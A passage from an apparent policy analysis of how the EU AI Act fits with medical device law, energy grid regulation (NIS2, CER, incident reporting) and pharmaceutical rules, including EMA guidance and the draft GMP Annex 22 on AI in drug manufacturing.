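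In return, the proposal gives the Commission new powers in Article 5 of the MDR. Paragraph 7 would let the Commission adapt the essential requirements for devices by delegated act, or add requirements for new risks and technologies. Paragraph 8 would require it to take the AI Act's core requirements into account whenever it used these powers, or certain others, for devices with high-risk AI. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that an AI Act requirement would therefore apply to a device only if a Commission act made it apply.

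This is much weaker than what Parliament and the Council later agreed for machinery.

| | Machinery, as adopted in July 2026 | Medical devices, as proposed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's task | Add requirements that reflect the AI Act's | Take the AI Act's requirements into account when making rules |
| AI Act provisions covered | Core requirements, quality management, log-keeping, monitoring and incident reports | Core requirements |
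| Level of protection | Consistent with the AI Act's | No such condition |
| Deadline | 2 August 2028 | None |

The missing provisions on monitoring and incident reports matter less for devices than they would for machines, because device law already covers both in detail. The missing deadline matters more, because the Commission could leave its powers unused without breaching paragraph 7 or 8, and the X-ray company would then have no specific legal duty to examine its training images for bias.

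The Commission's proposal would also limit the AI Act's reach by moving some medical software into lower device classes. Rule 11 has so far kept most medical software out of Class I, including most apps that patients use to manage their own illness. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) points out that the main benefit for devices that drop far enough is that they no longer need a notified body. AI in such devices would then no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1), even if device law stayed in Section A. The X-ray software is unlikely to fall to Class I, given what happens when it fails, but an app that advises patients on managing a chronic illness might.

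### Manufacturers

Industry associations support the move. The German electronics association ZVEI (*MDR-Update*, 2026) backs the Commission's simplification for medical software and AI but wants the new rules made more precise. The association of German chambers of commerce, DIHK (2026), complains that the AI Act makes software regulation more complex and overlaps with device law. A commentator quoted by the trade publication Medical Device Network said many in the sector think a single law would make clear how the requirements fit together, but was unsure when, or whether, the change would happen.

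The comparison of the two laws supports part of this complaint. Much of the second check adds little on risk management, quality management and updates. The complaint is weaker for training data and logs, where device law has no comparably detailed rules. If the Commission never replaced the AI Act's requirements on training data and logs, companies would save the most there, but patients would also lose the most protection.

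Some of the industry's concerns can be addressed without a move to Section B. The medical technology association BVMed (2026) asked Germany to make the existing device authorities clearly responsible for AI in devices, so that companies would not face delays or duplicate structures. Germany can do this in its national law implementing the AI Act. Article 2(13) already allows the Commission to reduce overlapping requirements within Section A.

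### Testing companies

The strongest opposition comes from the organisations that assess devices. The TÜV-Verband represents Germany's TÜV companies, which test and certify products. In an open letter with three other associations of testing and certification bodies, including Team-NB, it warned of a massive fall in safety if the EU adopted the reform unchanged, and insisted that the AI Act must also apply to medical devices. ZWP online, a dental news service, quotes the TÜV-Verband's managing director, Joachim Bühler, as arguing that the Commission was largely abandoning the precautionary principle. He feared that safety defects would often come to light only after someone suspected a problem or people had been harmed.

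As EU health ministers met in September 2026, TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that medical devices could drop out of the AI Act's scope almost unnoticed amid the wider reform.

The association's members have a financial interest in outside assessment. They would lose work directly if fewer devices were in the higher classes and fixed recertification ended. They would lose less from a move to Section B, because a notified body would still have to assess the X-ray software under device law and would not have to go through the designation procedure under the AI Act. Their objection to the move is therefore somewhat more credible than their objection to lower risk classes. The argument about precaution is also particularly strong for software, since a hospital may not notice for months that a program misses one case in ten.

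### Doctors and other health bodies

The German Medical Association, which does not sell assessments, supports the aim of making device approval faster and cheaper. But in its July 2026 opinion, it asks the legislators either to delete the move to Section B or to write the AI Act's core requirements and the deployer's duties into the MDR (Bundesärztekammer, 2026).

The association's main concern is human oversight. It argues that doctors are responsible for the whole course of diagnosis and treatment and cannot delegate that responsibility to a machine, so they must be able to ignore, reverse or stop what an AI system does. It considers this too important to leave to delegated acts. It also objects that the Commission could lower the requirements if it only had to take them into account, and proposes that the Commission be required to adopt them with the same level of patient safety.

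The point about hospitals' duties is especially strong because the Commission's new power would cover the safety and performance requirements for devices, which bind manufacturers. A delegated act could make the X-ray company build in an override button, but it could hardly oblige a hospital to appoint someone competent to use it. National law and professional rules already govern hospitals and doctors, so patients would keep some protection, but it would differ between member states.

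As a fallback, the Bundesärztekammer asks that the move take effect only once the replacement rules apply. As with machinery, there can be no gap in the rules before 2 August 2028. After that date, the risk of a gap is greater than for machinery because the Commission would have no deadline. The condition would be a small burden on manufacturers if the Commission worked quickly, and it would give them a reason to press for the new rules.

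The German medical research network TMF (2026) wants additions to the reform on software and AI, devices that institutions make for their own use, and open-source software. In its opinion *Proposal for a Regulation*, the EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups, welcomes simplification as long as it protects patient safety. Health Commissioner Olivér Várhelyi defended the plan before Parliament's health committee and promised "no compromise on safety" (EU Reporter, *‘Let me be very clear, there will be no compromise on safety’*).

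### The committee vote and what remains

The health committee (SANT) voted on 3 December 2026. Its text keeps most of the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The reactions suggest that the committee also kept the special treatment of AI in some form. In *MDR-Reform*, the industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomed improvements in how device law and the AI Act work together. It put the possible savings at €3.3 billion a year, but that figure is for the device reform in general and does not show how much the change to Annex I would save. On the same day, the TÜV-Verband said that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety and warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks.

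The reform follows the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament decides "on an equal footing with the Council", according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). The committee's position therefore does not change the law by itself. Parliament as a whole must back a negotiating position, its negotiators must agree on a text with the Council, and both institutions must adopt that text before it can become law.

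Parliament is likely to support the move, having voted for it by a large majority in March 2026 during the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council is harder to predict. Nine governments, including France's and Germany's, called for reforms to device law in November 2024, and their request was one reason for the Commission's proposal. But in May 2026 the Council's negotiators agreed to a deal that left devices in Section A. They may have opposed the move itself, or only preferred to handle it in the device reform.

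The X-ray company must plan before it knows whether the reform will pass. If the reform fails or comes too late, Articles 9 to 15 will apply to new products from 2 August 2028, except for any requirements the Commission has removed under Article 2(13). If the reform passes as proposed, the company will follow device law and any AI requirements the Commission adds to it, from a date nobody can yet predict. The company can safely invest in representative images and good clinical evidence, because device law requires both anyway. It has less reason to set up the AI Act's logging and data procedures early, but if many makers put off that work, more of them will need a notified body in the same few months of 2028.

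## Energy: AI in electricity, gas and heat supply

The AI Act regulates AI in the energy sector mainly through Annex III, its list of high-risk uses. No law in Annex I covers an electricity network as a whole, because a network is not a product sold with a CE marking. Classification depends on what the software does in the network, not on the equipment it runs on. High-risk systems in this group must meet Articles 9 to 15 from 2 December 2027, eight months before AI in products must do so. Energy companies also follow EU laws on cybersecurity and resilience, which hardly mention AI but deal with some of the same failures.

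### The scope of Annex III, point 2

Point 2 covers AI systems meant as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or "in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity". The latest official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May. Under the draft, electricity supply includes generation, transmission, distribution, storage and retail supply, as well as power exchanges and companies that arrange for customers to shift their consumption. Gas supply runs from production to the final supplier. Heating means district heating and cooling, so a household boiler does not count. Point 2 does not cover oil, hydrogen or the nuclear parts of a nuclear power station, though the station's ordinary electrical equipment could be covered.

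ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* gives the text of a recital that limits this scope. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure itself, or people and property, but be "not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm in a data centre fits, because the computers run without it until there is a fire. Components that serve only cybersecurity do not count.

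In the European Commission's view, a system must also be used by a critical entity to be high-risk under point 2. A critical entity is an organisation that a member state has identified under the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive as providing an essential service. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these entities. A disconnection system could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator but not at a small municipal utility that the state has not identified as critical.

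This limit makes some sense, since recital 55 concerns large-scale harm, but it is hard to find in the Act. The Act uses the CER Directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers equipment, networks and systems necessary for an essential service, whether or not a state has identified their operator. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges. A court could read point 2 more broadly.

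The limit also creates a problem for suppliers, because an operator may have to keep its status as a critical entity confidential. The European Commission replies that a supplier can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that an operator can require compliance in its contract without giving the reason. A supplier with many utility customers will probably build one compliant version for all of them. If it sells the software only for non-critical use, a critical entity that uses it as a safety component may become the provider under Article 25, with all the provider's duties.

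### Lighter duties for critical infrastructure

As with most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses a point 2 system itself. Two further concessions are specific to critical infrastructure.

Under Article 49, the provider registers the system at national level and not in the EU database, most of which is public. This is presumably to avoid giving attackers a list of targets. Read literally, however, the article requires a provider to register its system in the EU database if it decides that the system poses no significant risk and uses the exemption in Article 6(3). A system judged to pose no significant risk would then be more visible to the public than a high-risk one. In recital 22, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislators justify the registration of exempted systems by the need for market surveillance and public accountability, but do not discuss critical infrastructure.

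Operators also do not have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, because Article 27(1), in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, excludes point 2 systems from that duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. The exemption seems reasonable for a pressure sensor, but it is harder to defend for software that chooses which districts lose power first, because the same people can be cut off repeatedly.

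### Four systems of one grid operator

Suppose a company runs a regional electricity network and its government has identified it as a critical entity. The company uses one AI system to forecast demand, another to predict which transformers need repair, a third to prevent overloads by disconnecting parts of the network, and a fourth to detect intrusions.

The European Commission would treat an AI system used in electricity, gas or heat supply as a safety component only if it performs one of six functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting when maintenance is needed to prevent them, preventing harm, limiting it, reducing its consequences, or supervising another safety system. The system must also directly protect the physical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes this as a narrow gateway into the high-risk category.

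The demand forecast is not high-risk. The company uses it to plan how much power its lines must carry. The European Commission lists an almost identical system as an example that falls outside point 2, because other systems handle the core safety functions. If the forecast is wrong, staff can reroute power, and protective relays (switches that cut off a line when the current is too high) still work. The July 2026 amendment also supports this result because it excludes pure performance optimisation.

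The classification of predictive maintenance is uncertain. Software that finds worn parts before they fail performs the second of the six functions, and the European Commission mentions it under that function. Yet the Commission places predictive maintenance outside point 2 for gas pipelines, because independent safety systems keep working, and for road infrastructure, because the software is one precaution among several. It gives no example for electricity.

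Whether the transformer software is high-risk probably depends on how the company uses its predictions. If engineers still inspect every transformer at fixed intervals and the relays can isolate a faulty one, a missed warning should be harmless, and the software is not high-risk. But the company might cancel the regular inspections to save money and send engineers only when the software predicts a fault. A missed warning could then lead to a fire that nothing else would have prevented, and there would be a good case for classifying the same program, with unchanged code, as a safety component.

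Automatic disconnection is probably high-risk. An overloaded line heats up, sags and can start a fire, and if it fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines. The company's software disconnects some customers before this happens. This closely resembles an example the European Commission gives for the fifth function, AI that triggers a safe stop in a dangerous condition, although the Commission does not include automatic disconnection in its examples.

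An operator could object that recital 55 excludes the software as necessary for the grid to function, since no modern grid can run without overload protection. But that reading would exempt the most important protective systems, and a recital cannot override the articles of the Act. The operator could argue more persuasively that it has conventional relays, because the Commission wants classification to take account of backups that could prevent the harm. However, engineers install backups mainly where a failure would be dangerous, and a relay gives no protection if the software cuts off a hospital when no line is overloaded.

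The case is less clear if the software only advises staff to disconnect customers. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page with the same examples as the draft guidelines, lists a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown as falling under point 2. It excludes a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage so that staff can switch loads. Switching loads is a decision about load distribution, so the two systems are difficult to distinguish. The page excludes the second because its warning is one of several precautions, but the same could be true of the first.

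Intrusion detection that looks only for hackers is not high-risk, because the exclusion for cybersecurity applies. The European Commission's example is a program that monitors network traffic and alerts security staff, and is independent of the systems that control the physical grid. Cameras, radar and drone controls that directly protect a site against physical intruders are high-risk. A product that combines both functions no longer serves cybersecurity alone. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a program that responds to a hacker by disconnecting a substation, because that program would operate the grid's switches.

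The examples for gas and heating are all systems that are not high-risk. They are the pipeline maintenance tool and robots that patrol a heating plant but cannot intervene when they find a fault. Gas operators can draw an analogy with water supply, where the Commission treats an AI pressure sensor as high-risk. A system that monitors a gas main for dangerous pressure should also be high-risk, since a burst gas main is at least as dangerous as a burst water main.

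The draft has a more general weakness. For products, the Commission also treats AI as a safety component if its failure endangers people, whatever its purpose, and the July amendment confirmed this in Article 6(1b). But for infrastructure, the Commission requires a protective function. For example, an AI system might adjust the voltage in a network to save energy. If an error could damage equipment in thousands of homes, the system seems to be a safety component under Article 6(1b) but not under the draft. Recital 55 supports the draft, but the article is the binding text.

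The Commission can still correct this. It published the draft two months before the amendment appeared in the Official Journal and took comments until 23 July. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### What energy law already requires

Whatever its status under the AI Act, the disconnection software is part of a network that three other EU laws protect.

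The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, covers medium-sized and large companies in electricity, gas and district heating, and all critical entities regardless of size. They must manage the risks to their computer systems, including risks from suppliers, and prepare for incidents and recovery. Senior management must approve the measures and can be liable for breaches. A company that uses the disconnection software must therefore control who can change it, check the supplier's security and be able to run the network if the software fails.

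The CER Directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2557, deals with threats such as storms, sabotage and accidents. A critical entity must assess what could interrupt its service and take measures to prevent interruptions or recover from them. The directive does not apply to matters that NIS2 covers.

The electricity cybersecurity network code, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366, is the only one of the three written for the power sector alone. It covers cyberattacks that could disrupt electricity flows between countries. Authorities classify companies as high-impact or critical-impact by how much damage an attack on them could do. Both groups must apply minimum security controls, and critical-impact companies must apply stricter ones to their most important systems. The controls also cover buying equipment and software.

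These laws overlap with the AI Act on risk management and on the security requirement in Article 15, but much less on the quality of the model. Suppose a developer trained the disconnection software on records from before most houses in the region had solar panels. On a bright, cold day, power flows through the network in a direction that was rare in those records, and the software disconnects the wrong area. This error involves no attack or security failure. Separate EU grid rules require operators to keep voltage and frequency within limits, whatever software they use, but do not regulate training data. Article 10 of the AI Act would require the developer to check before use whether the data represented the network as it is now.

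The AI Act adds a check on the model that energy law largely lacked, so the complaint about double regulation is weaker here than for medical devices, where sector law already requires extensive evidence that the product works. The duplication in energy is mainly in reporting.

### Reporting one incident under several laws

Suppose attackers alter the sensor readings that reach the disconnection software the operator bought from a supplier. The software cuts off a town's electricity for six hours, and a patient who depends on a home ventilator dies. From December 2027, four laws could require a report of the incident.

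| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity cybersecurity network code | A cyberattack above a set level of seriousness | Grid operator | 4 hours after establishing that the attack is reportable |
| NIS2 Directive | A significant incident affecting computer systems or the services they support | Grid operator | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report a month later |
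| CER Directive | A significant disruption of an essential service | Grid operator | First notice within 24 hours, detailed report within a month |
| AI Act | A serious incident linked to a high-risk AI system | Provider of the software | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

The operator may not need to report the incident under the CER Directive, because the cause was a cyberattack, which NIS2 covers. If a storm had destroyed the sensors, the CER Directive would be the more natural basis for the report. If the software had failed without an attack, the network code would not apply, since it covers only malicious acts, but NIS2 still could.

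The AI Act sets a high threshold for reporting power cuts. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, disruption of critical infrastructure triggers a report only if it is "serious and irreversible", and the town has its electricity back after six hours. The supplier must report because someone died. Without a death, serious harm to a person, or serious damage to property or the environment, the AI Act would probably not have required a report, but NIS2 still would have.

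If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73(9) limits what it must report under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights. A grid operator that develops its own software could rely on this if NIS2 and the CER Directive count as equivalent. This is uncertain, because both focus on disrupted services, whereas the AI Act also covers an injury to one person with no disruption. A supplier outside those two laws has no such relief. In the example, the operator and the supplier would send the authorities separate accounts of the same night, on different schedules.

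In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single portal for reports under NIS2, the CER Directive and several other laws. The portal would save the operator some paperwork, but aligning the different reporting triggers and deadlines would require changes to the laws.

### Who supervises the operator

Under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, the national authority that supervises a bank also enforces the Act for high-risk AI systems directly connected with the bank's financial services, such as credit scoring. A member state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination, but usually the authority overseeing these systems already knows the bank's business. The Act also accepts much of a bank's existing internal governance as compliance with its quality management rules.

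The Act has no such provision for energy. Each member state decides which market surveillance authority is responsible for point 2 systems, and that authority may have no experience with power grids. In a 2025 draft law, the German government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates the country's electricity and gas networks. Elsewhere, an operator could answer to a general AI authority for its disconnection software, a cybersecurity agency under NIS2, another body under the CER Directive and an energy regulator for its tariffs and network access.

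In recital 4 of *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislators urge the Commission and national authorities to avoid overlaps and inconsistent interpretations. That is sensible, but a recital does not create a procedure for settling disagreements between authorities. After a blackout, for example, the AI authority might find that the model needs retraining, while the cybersecurity agency wants the software frozen until its investigation ends. The operator would then need the two to agree.

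Copying the rule for banks would not fully solve this. Financial supervisors have long examined the statistical models banks use to calculate risk, so credit-scoring software is close to their normal work. Many energy regulators deal mainly with economic regulation and have no comparable experience. A member state might do better to give the task to its cybersecurity agency, which already inspects the same control rooms, or to require the authorities to inspect together.

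### Why Article 2(13) does not help energy operators

The grid operator cannot benefit from Article 2(13), the procedure for reducing overlaps between the AI Act and product law, because it covers only the product route and the disconnection software is high-risk through Annex III. The procedure also allows the Commission to compare the AI Act only with Section A laws, which do not include NIS2, the CER Directive or the network code. The Commission therefore could not use it to lift Article 15's requirement to protect the software against attack, even if it found that NIS2 protected the software equally well.

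An energy company could benefit indirectly if it bought a regulated product, such as gas storage pressure equipment with a built-in AI safety system. The relief would go to the product's maker.

The exemption in Article 6(3) is of little use for safety systems either. It covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to completed human work, the detection of patterns in past decisions, and preparatory tasks. Software that cuts off a line fits none of these, and the European Commission reaches the same conclusion about the data centre fire alarm. Osborne Clarke expects in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers assume.

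The Commission can take energy law into account when deciding whether to remove a use from Annex III. Article 7(3) allows removal if the use no longer poses significant risks, and one of the criteria is how far existing EU law already prevents the harm. But removal ends all the high-risk requirements for that use, so the Commission could not drop only the security rules that NIS2 duplicates and keep the rules on training data, which energy law lacks. A mechanism like Article 2(13) would make more sense for energy than for some products, because the overlap is confined to a few requirements.

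Operators that develop their own AI can combine some of the required risk and quality management with their existing procedures, because Articles 9(10) and 17(3), which allow this, are not limited to products. An operator that buys its software has only a deployer's duties, such as overseeing and monitoring the system.

### The Commission's plans for AI in energy

The European Commission wants the energy sector to use much more AI. It published its plans in June 2026 in the *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026), a policy paper and not a law. Conventus Law counts seven flagship actions and about €265 million for research and innovation. The plans include three-party agreements on grid connections, an EU rating scheme for data centres and simpler exchange of energy data across borders. A separate part covers trust, cybersecurity and skills, according to Digital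 Policy Alert's *European Commission released Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in Energy Sector* (2026).

The largest promised benefit comes from moving consumption to hours when electricity is cheap. The Commission estimates that digital tools could save consumers €71 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU roadmap says digital energy tools could cut consumer costs*. This figure does not measure what AI in grids has saved so far.

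Most of the software for this purpose forecasts or optimises, so it will probably fall outside the high-risk rules, and the AI Act should do little to slow the plans. The solar industry is more worried about equipment. In pv Europe's *Europe's energy system gets a digital blueprint*, the association SolarPower Europe calls the roadmap an important framework but says its success depends on installing smart grids and smart meters faster.

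The same plans could make the Commission's narrow reading of point 2 harder to maintain. A company that controls the charging of 200,000 electric cars uses AI to optimise charging by finding the cheapest hours. If an error started all the chargers at once, demand could jump by more than a gigawatt within seconds, about the output of a large power station. The software acts directly on the grid, without control room staff in between. Under the Commission's draft, it would probably not be high-risk because it has no protective function, but Article 6(1b) would make it a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

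Serious overloads are rare, so one operator's records give developers of protective systems few examples for training a model. Data from several operators would make it easier to test a disconnection system on failures that its own network has never had. According to Enlit, the Commission planned to start work on gaps in energy data in the last quarter of 2026.

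## Chemicals and pharmaceuticals: AI that produces evidence for regulators

Annex III, point 2 of the AI Act covers the supply of gas and electricity but not chemical plants or drug factories. Annex I, the list of product laws, includes neither medicines law nor REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. Under REACH, Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit data on its hazards.

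Much of the AI in these industries produces evidence for regulators. A model predicts that a molecule will not damage the liver, or that a solvent will not kill fish, and a company sends the prediction to an authority. The authority judges the substance and decides whether the evidence is good enough, as it would for a laboratory test. The model does not need to be assessed as a high-risk AI system unless the AI Act covers it for another reason, for example because it is also a medical device.

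### The exemption for scientific research

Some of this AI is outside the Act. Article 2(6), in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, exempts AI systems and models specifically developed and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts work on an AI system before it goes on sale, such as training and laboratory testing, but not testing in real-world conditions.

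If a drug company trains a model to propose new molecules and uses it only in its own laboratories, Article 2(6) exempts the model from the Act. The exemption does not cover a general chatbot that the same chemists use to summarise papers, because the chatbot was not developed specifically for research. Recital 25 confirms that such tools remain subject to the Act. If the company later also used the molecule model to check finished products, research would no longer be the model's sole purpose.

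Clinical trials are a harder case because, although a trial is research, a model that sets a participant's dose can injure someone. EFPIA, the European federation of drug makers, argues that the exemption covers every AI tool used solely to research and develop medicines. Yet EFPIA's *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle* asks regulators to clarify the exemption, including for clinical trials, so the industry evidently doesn't consider the point settled. *Pharmaceutical companies face wait on EU AI regulation question*, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons a year before the high-risk rules were originally due to start, found the official position unclear. The chapter on regulated products in the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 has no example from drug development.

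EFPIA's fallback argument is stronger because it does not depend on the wording of the exemption. Most AI tools for developing medicines are not covered by the product laws in Annex I or the uses listed in Annex III, so they cannot be high-risk even without the exemption. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) takes the same view of most AI used in a medicine's life cycle. The exemption therefore makes little practical difference to a model that proposes molecules. It matters more for AI that would otherwise be high-risk, such as diagnostic software that helps choose trial participants and counts as a medical device.

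### A drug candidate from the laboratory to approval

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for approval across the EU. Its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle*, adopted in September 2024 after a consultation, sets out its expectations for AI. The paper is not binding, but EMA may not accept evidence from a company that disregards it.

The 2023 draft used the term "high risk", but the AI Act defines that term differently, so the agency replaced it with two of its own, as RAPS's *EMA adopts reflection paper on AI/ML* reports. AI has "high patient risk" if it affects patients' safety and "high regulatory impact" if it substantially affects a regulator's decision. For example, a model that sets doses in a small early trial has high patient risk, while one that analyses the results of the final trial has high regulatory impact, even if it never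 affects anyone's treatment.

A company could be looking for a tablet to treat polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition in which cysts enlarge the kidneys. It could use AI at every stage, but the rules would differ from stage to stage.

| Stage | Use of AI | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Choosing which molecules to make | No specific rules, unless the results go to a regulator |
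| Laboratory and animal studies | Predicting a safe first dose for people | Good laboratory practice, where it applies |
| Clinical trials | Measuring kidneys on scans | Clinical Trials Regulation and good clinical practice |
| Approval | Drafting the product information | Medicines law |
| Manufacture | Inspecting tablets | Good manufacturing practice |
| After sale | Sorting reports of side effects | Good pharmacovigilance practice |

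In drug discovery, a poor model usually harms only the company that developed it, which wastes money on molecules that don't work. EMA therefore considers the regulatory impact low at this stage. If the company later uses the model's results as evidence, it must follow the principles for laboratory and animal studies. The agency also wants the company to check the data for bias against people with less common gene variants.

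Before the first human trial, the company uses a model to predict which dose the liver can tolerate. Researchers can normally refine their models as data come in, but an error in this model could injure the first volunteers, so EMA may expect the company to specify its analysis in advance and test the model on new data.

The strictest rules apply to the pivotal trial, the large late-stage trial on which approval mainly depends. Half the participants take the drug and half a placebo, and software uses scans to measure how fast their kidneys grow. The company must freeze the software and document it in the statistical analysis plan before anyone learns who took the drug. Otherwise it could adjust the software after seeing the results and keep the version that made the drug look best, perhaps without meaning to. If the company changes the analysis after that point, EMA no longer accepts the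 result as confirmation that the drug works.

For the same reason, the software must not keep learning during the trial. Before the trial, the company should also test it on scans taken after the software was developed, from patients like those in the trial. This guards against overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere, and against data leakage, where information from the test data has entered the training.

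For AI with high patient risk or high regulatory impact, EMA may request the full model architecture, the development logs and the training data, unless it has already qualified the method for that use. According to Pinsent Masons, the drug industry association EFPIA believes companies can show that they understand a model well enough without disclosing extensive proprietary information. But a regulator can hardly rule out data leakage without examining the training data, even if less disclosure may be enough to show how the model works in general.

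A language model can help draft the product information, but only under close human supervision, because it may write plausible text that is wrong. If the approved instructions refer doctors to an AI application for choosing the dose, EMA assesses the medicine and the application together. The application may also need a conformity assessment as a medical device. Doctors must have a fallback treatment plan in case the application fails.

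EMA is less strict about AI that sorts reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale, and allows such models to keep learning as reports arrive. The agency therefore accepts or rejects continued learning depending on the task, a distinction that its guidance on manufacturing did not originally make.

In January 2026, EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development. The principles, set out in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), apply to AI that generates or analyses evidence, from laboratory studies to manufacturing and monitoring after sale. Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice* lists the first four as human-centred design, a risk-based approach, adherence to relevant standards, and a clear context of use. The FDA (2026) hopes that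 AI will reduce animal testing by predicting toxicity better.

The principles are too general for the kidney company to work out from them how to test its software. They are still useful because later guidance in both jurisdictions should build on them. A company normally wants to run one pivotal trial for both markets, which would be difficult if one agency required a frozen model and the other did not.

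### Tablet inspection and the draft Annex 22

Medicine factories must follow the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectors check that they do. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* presented a new annex on AI in July 2025. EMA's inspectors drafted it with PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, so that the same text could apply well beyond the EU.

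The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data. It would keep three kinds of model out of these applications:

- dynamic models, which continue to learn while in use
- models with probabilistic output, which may give different answers to the same input
- generative AI, including large language models

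The draft's rules on testing suggest the reason for the exclusions, which the draft does not explain. Suppose the company wants a camera system to reject cracked tablets, which might deliver the wrong dose. The company must first describe every kind of image the system will see, including rare defects, and divide them into subgroups, such as cracks and chips. It must then set a pass mark at least as high as the performance of the process the system replaces.

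If human inspectors catch 96% of cracked tablets, the camera system must do so too, and the test must be large enough to show it. A test with 25 cracked tablets is too small, because a system that catches only 89% on average would still find all 25 about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the system catches at least 96%, the company needs to test it on 74 cracked tablets with no misses.

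The developers must never have had access to the test images. Where possible, the company also uses a tool such as a heat map to see which part of each image led to a rejection. This could reveal that the system was reacting to a scratch on the conveyor belt. If the system's confidence in its result for a tablet is low, it should perhaps mark the tablet "undecided". Once the system is running, staff monitor its performance and check whether conditions such as the lighting have changed.

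All this evidence concerns one fixed model. If the model keeps learning after testing, the test results no longer describe the version in use. If it can produce different results for the same tablet, a single correct result is weaker evidence.

*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes further problems with language models. A manufacturer cannot prove that its test data are independent of the training data if it does not know what the developer trained the model on. The model's explanation of an answer is a justification after the fact. Its internal probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true, so they are a poor basis for deciding when it should answer "undecided".

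These are good reasons for caution, but they do not quite support the draft's logic, which presents the exclusion of generative AI as following from the exclusions of dynamic and probabilistic models. A company can freeze a language model and switch off the randomness in its output, which makes it neither dynamic nor, in principle, probabilistic. The objections about unknown training data and unreliable explanations would still apply and would justify the exclusion better.

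The factory may use a language model for non-critical tasks, such as drafting training material, if a qualified person checks that its output is suitable.

### The dispute over generative AI in drug factories

EMA received about 1,300 comments on the draft, according to its notes of a meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). Many opposed the exclusions. In *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*, the Finnish research consortium LifeFactFuture objected to "black and white categorical bans" and feared that European companies would fall behind American ones.

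The agency is now reconsidering whether to classify models as deterministic or probabilistic. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its group of manufacturing inspectors, said in an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafting group must decide whether to look instead at how models affect patients and products, and at how manufacturers can reduce the risk.

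To help it decide, the agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions put to experts. The agency asked whether guardrails (technical limits on what a model can do) can reliably stop invented data, and how they stay effective when the model changes. It also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards.

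The answer probably depends on how easily someone can detect an error. If a language model summarises the records of a production problem, a qualified employee can check the summary against the records. If it decides whether to release a batch of tablets, a mistake may go unnoticed until patients take them. An approach based on impact could allow the summary and forbid the decision. But it would make inspections harder, because an inspector can quickly tell whether a model is generative but needs expertise to judge whether its guardrails work.

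Some comments asked for more rules. O'Connell noted that most comments on training data wanted a separate section on training data and bias. The draft has detailed sections on test data but none on training data, even though the Commission's consultation page mentions training data quality as a point of emphasis. Article 10 of the AI Act covers training data, but it does not apply to the tablet camera. A good test should still expose most of the defects that poor training data cause.

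In February 2026, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow the existing GMP annex on computerised systems, which applies to AI but was not written for it.

The dispute also shows that leaving AI to sector law does not always mean lighter regulation. The AI Act lets even high-risk systems continue learning, provided the developer controls the risk of biased feedback, and it does not ban language models from any factory. The medicines inspectors proposed a stricter rule for systems that the Act does not classify as high-risk.

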